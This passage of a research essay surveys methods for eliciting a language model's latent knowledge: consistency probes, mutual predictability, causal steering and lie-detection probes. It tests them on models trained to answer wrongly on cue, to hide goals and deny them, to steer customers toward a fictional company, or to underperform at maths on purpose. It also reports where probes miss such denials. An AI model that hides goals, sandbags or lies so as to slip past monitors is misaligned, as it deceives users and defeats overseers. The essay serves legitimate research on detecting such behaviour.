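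The argument is strong if a probe would have to compute the human judge's answer itself. But a model that predicts human writing may already have computed that answer, in which case the probe only has to read it. In the example, Alice's opinion is easier to read than truth, because a probe needs a length of 1.33 to give her answers scores of ±2 and a length of 4 to do the same for truth. Simplicity measured by probe length amounts to salience, so the simplest feature is the one that PCA would have returned anyway.

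The same reader doubted that a model would store truth so simply for sentences about things no human understands, and worried more that the model might not compute whether those sentences are true at all. This is a bigger concern once training is no longer tied to human text, so the reader wanted to see such methods tried on systems like Go programs, which don't learn from true sentences.

Burns replied that he expects future models to store truth much as current ones store sentiment. He also hoped to combine enough properties that only truth would have all of them, rather than rely on simplicity alone.

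### Adding logical rules

CCS checks only that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts. A stricter test could use statements joined by "and", so that a candidate must accept "P and Q" exactly when it accepts both P and Q. This rule can exclude some versions of human opinion. Suppose a candidate tracks the majority view of three people, each of whom is perfectly consistent:

| | P | Q | P and Q |
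|---|---|---|---|
| First person | True | True | True |
| Second person | True | False | False |
| Third person | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

The majority accepts P and accepts Q but rejects "P and Q", so this candidate fails. A candidate that tracked any one of the three people would pass.

Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to avoid trivial distractions such as "Banana" and "Shed", but not simulated beliefs. A feature that represents somebody's beliefs will tend to satisfy any rule that beliefs satisfy, so adding rules doesn't single out the model's own beliefs. They summarize Levinstein and Herrmann as arguing that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth, and as reporting that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth.

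Strict consistency rules can also lead a researcher to reject the candidate that tracks truth. Suppose a candidate is right on 90% of statements, with unrelated errors, and that P and Q are independent and each true half the time. It then breaks the "and" rule in about 18% of cases, while a candidate that tracks the opinions of a coherent but mistaken persona may never break it. A researcher who keeps only the most consistent candidate would then choose the one that matches the persona.

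### Mutual predictability

Wen and colleagues score a set of labels by its mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label from the others. For a set $D$ of questions $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it is

$$\mathcal P_\theta(D)=\sum_i\log P_\theta\bigl(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\bigr)$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a label after reading the other labelled examples in its prompt. If all the labels follow one concept that the model understands, each label is easy to predict. Giving every question the same label would also score well, so the full score subtracts the number of logical contradictions:

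$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal P_\theta(D)-\mathcal I(D)$$

For example, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct, and $\mathcal I$ counts the pairs that break this rule. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a question, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. The table compares the accuracy of the resulting models with that of CCS and of models trained on reference labels.

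| Task | Mutual predictability | CCS | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Maths solutions | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
| Helpful and harmless replies | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | not given | 80.5% |

The reference labels for helpful and harmless replies came from human annotators, and the others were the correct answers.

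A researcher who already has a list of splits could skip the search and score each one. With 20 splits, both polarities and 1,000 questions, this takes 40,000 predictions. The score can also determine the polarity, because the prompts contain the words "True" and "False" and the model has learned what those words mean. Small differences in probability add up over 1,000 questions. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 under one candidate and 0.7 under another, the total log-probabilities are −105 and −357.

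However, the score measures how predictable the labels are, and a well-known person's opinions can be very predictable. After reading enough examples that follow a popular misconception, a model trained on human writing may continue the pattern. The 90.9% result shows that the score favored truth over the misconceptions on that data set. But informed people know those answers, so the result doesn't show whether the score tracks truth or informed opinion.

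The gender task comes closer to a question no human can answer. The model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written, and five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The method did as well as training on the correct labels, so the split it chose wasn't just tracking the guesses a person would make. But people often reveal their gender in their writing and rarely publish guesses about a stranger's gender, so the truth was probably more useful than human guesses for predicting the training text. If every textbook made the same mistake about a scientific question, the mistake would be more useful than the truth for predicting that text.

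Wen and colleagues also built a task to make their method fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, a preference the model couldn't have predicted. The method did no better than chance, which they take as evidence that it can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the model. The result doesn't show whether the score or the search caused the failure. A model might infer the rule from enough labelled pairs, so the sun split might still score highly if it were already on the list.

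Without the logical rules, accuracy on the misconceptions was only moderately worse, but on the helpfulness task the search almost always ended by giving every pair the same label.

### Changing the activations

A causal test checks whether the model uses the information a probe detects, by changing the activations along a candidate split's direction and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *MechELK* (2026) describes a method that locates activations that seem to carry knowledge, uses causal probing to separate knowledge from accidental correlations, and then steers the model to express the knowledge it found. The method identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's own output was wrong or evasive.

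The result of a causal test depends on which behaviour it measures. Suppose the model in the example always gives Alice's opinion when answering questions. Pushing its activations along her axis would change its answers, but pushing them along the truth axis would not. A causal test on direct answers would therefore choose Alice's axis, and so fail in a situation where researchers want a probe because they don't trust the model's output.

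*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* also gives a reason for caution. Directions computed as the difference between the average true and average false activations changed the models' output far more than directions from logistic regression did, even though the two types of probe recovered the truth about equally well.

A better test would use behaviour that depends on a belief even when the model denies holding it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact while denying that they know it. One model writes replies that fit a female user but says it doesn't know the user's gender. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained similar models, including one that uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French. A researcher could push the activations along each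 candidate direction and see which one changes the translation to masculine forms.

For a question no human can answer, the researcher would need a task that the model does differently depending on the answer, such as designing an experiment. No published causal test seems to compare a list of competing splits.

### How many personas the list has to cover

All these tests get harder as the list of splits grows. Burns expects a short list, but Farquhar and colleagues expect a long one that includes the views of many groups and famous people, and each of these views could be as consistent as the truth.

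An early critic of CCS made a similar argument based on role-play. A model that can imitate many kinds of people might also imitate superhuman systems with many political outlooks. This could produce hundreds of candidate splits that disagree in complicated, overlapping ways, and the majority might not be right. The critic accepted that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the rest, but wanted experimental evidence.

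Another reader suggested that a model might not store truth as a single feature. It could store groups of claims separately, such as those about climate or those that divide two political parties, and combine the groups as needed. If a speaker can accept or reject each of 20 groups, there are $2^{20}$ consistent sets of opinions, or about a million. If people can check claims in 15 of the groups, one correct label in each determines whether to accept or reject that group. The other five groups still allow $2^5 = 32$ sets of opinions, all of which agree with every available label.

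A commenter objected that a model can't hold more features than its parameters allow. This limits the number of groups, but not the number of ways to combine them. A listing method might find the 20 directions in this case, but none would work on questions outside its own group. We would then have to choose a sign for each group separately, by running the tests on hard questions from that group.

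### Models that answer wrongly on cue

Researchers can test these methods on models whose knowledge they control. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes 96 such "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 data sets. Each was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

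In the hardest test, the researchers applied probes to Bob's hard questions. They measured how much of the gap between two reference probes each probe closed. The lower reference probe, trained to predict Bob's answers, had an average AUROC of 0.53, and the upper one, trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, had 0.87.

| Probe | Trained on | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
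| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |
| PCA | All questions | 36% |

With both easy and hard questions from Alice's prompts, logistic regression on contrast pairs closed 89% of the gap on Bob's questions.

CCS and PCA did much worse when given the hard questions and Bob's prompts, even though they need no labels and so should have benefited from the extra data. Truth could still be found in the activations, since a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts closed 98% of the gap. One likely explanation is that mixing the two characters made some other feature more prominent. In that case, a list of splits might have recovered truth. Nobody seems to have tried this, although the researchers released the models and data.

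Prompt wording again made a large difference. On Mistral-7B, PCA trained on all questions closed 35% of the gap with one prompt format, but with a mixture of formats it did slightly worse than the lower reference. It closed 67% of the gap when every prompt ended with a question about whether the statement was factually correct.

A supervised probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to read either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output, because the two match on her questions. Probes from middle layers usually stayed correct on Bob's questions, while probes from later layers sometimes reproduced his errors. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on familiar questions as at the best layer. CCS and PCA rarely reproduced Bob's errors when trained on Alice's easy questions, but they were less accurate to begin with.

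The same study tested a method that flags suspicious answers without deciding what is true. The method records a probe's scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measures how unusual the scores are on a new question. Using supervised probes, it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. It could show which questions to examine when two candidate splits disagree.

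Quirky models can be used to test whether a probe tracks truth when the model's output is false, but not whether it can separate truth from informed human opinion, because people know the answers to all the questions used. Bob's errors also follow simple rules that the models learned in a short final stage of training, whereas a real model would learn human opinions alongside everything else.

### Models with hidden goals

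A model's knowledge of its own goals may be a better test, since an observer can't tell from a denial alone whether it is false. The test works only if the model believes it has the goal. Cooney and colleagues point out that to show a model holds a belief it denies, researchers already need some way to detect that belief, so the test models can contain only beliefs that some method can already find.

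They looked for the beliefs in the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and trained 13 models that state a hidden belief there but deny it in the answer. They also checked whether the beliefs affected what the models did on new tasks. Models based on Qwen 3.6 with a hidden belief about the user's gender acted on it in 78% of new cases where it was relevant. The model that Cywiński and colleagues trained to treat the user as female still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

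Detectors that had worked on models prompted to lie did much worse on these models. Balanced accuracy averages a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained hidden beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

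A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected examples whose chain of thought revealed the belief. Badly placed thresholds explain part of the drop for the other detectors. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning they ranked a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same models and one of their own. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model says something it has reason to think false. The evidence is usually in the transcript, so a labeller mostly has to check for contradictions. This gets around the lack of labels on hard questions if a probe trained on such contradictions also detects lies about other things.

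The probes separated false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.997. On 90 politically sensitive questions that Chinese models sometimes answer truthfully and sometimes with the official position, all the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This is close to separating a group's stated view from the model's own, although the researchers relied on another company's model to judge which answers were false.

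The improvement over Cooney and colleagues' results may come from larger, more varied training data and more flexible probes. The choice of test cases may also have helped, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and honest denials that it didn't. A simpler method, asking the model whether the last reply was truthful and comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No", did about as well. Its median AUROC on the hidden-goal models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of the best probes.

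A reliable lie probe could help researchers choose between candidate splits. They would ask the model a question on which the splits disagree and check whether the probe flags its answer as a lie. On one hidden-goal model, the probe detected 94% of lies and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers. At those rates, a flag multiplies the odds that the model believes the opposite of its answer by 47, and no flag multiplies the odds that it is sincere by about 16. Nobody has measured these rates on factual questions beyond human knowledge. The hidden-goal models also weren't trained to evade the probes, and Burns accepted that his own proposal wouldn't be robust enough for developers to train a model against.

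The method can also fail on the model with the 94% result. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally when the prompt described a free-tier user. If a free-tier user asked about the hidden goal, the model gave the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2% of these denials, no higher than its rate for honest answers. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal.

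Something similar may explain the lowest AUROC, 0.63, for a model that deliberately does badly at maths. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which suggests that the model hadn't held the belief in the earlier context. A persona that gives the answers an informed human would give could behave like the free-tier persona, repeating a mistaken consensus without any sign of lying for the probe to detect.
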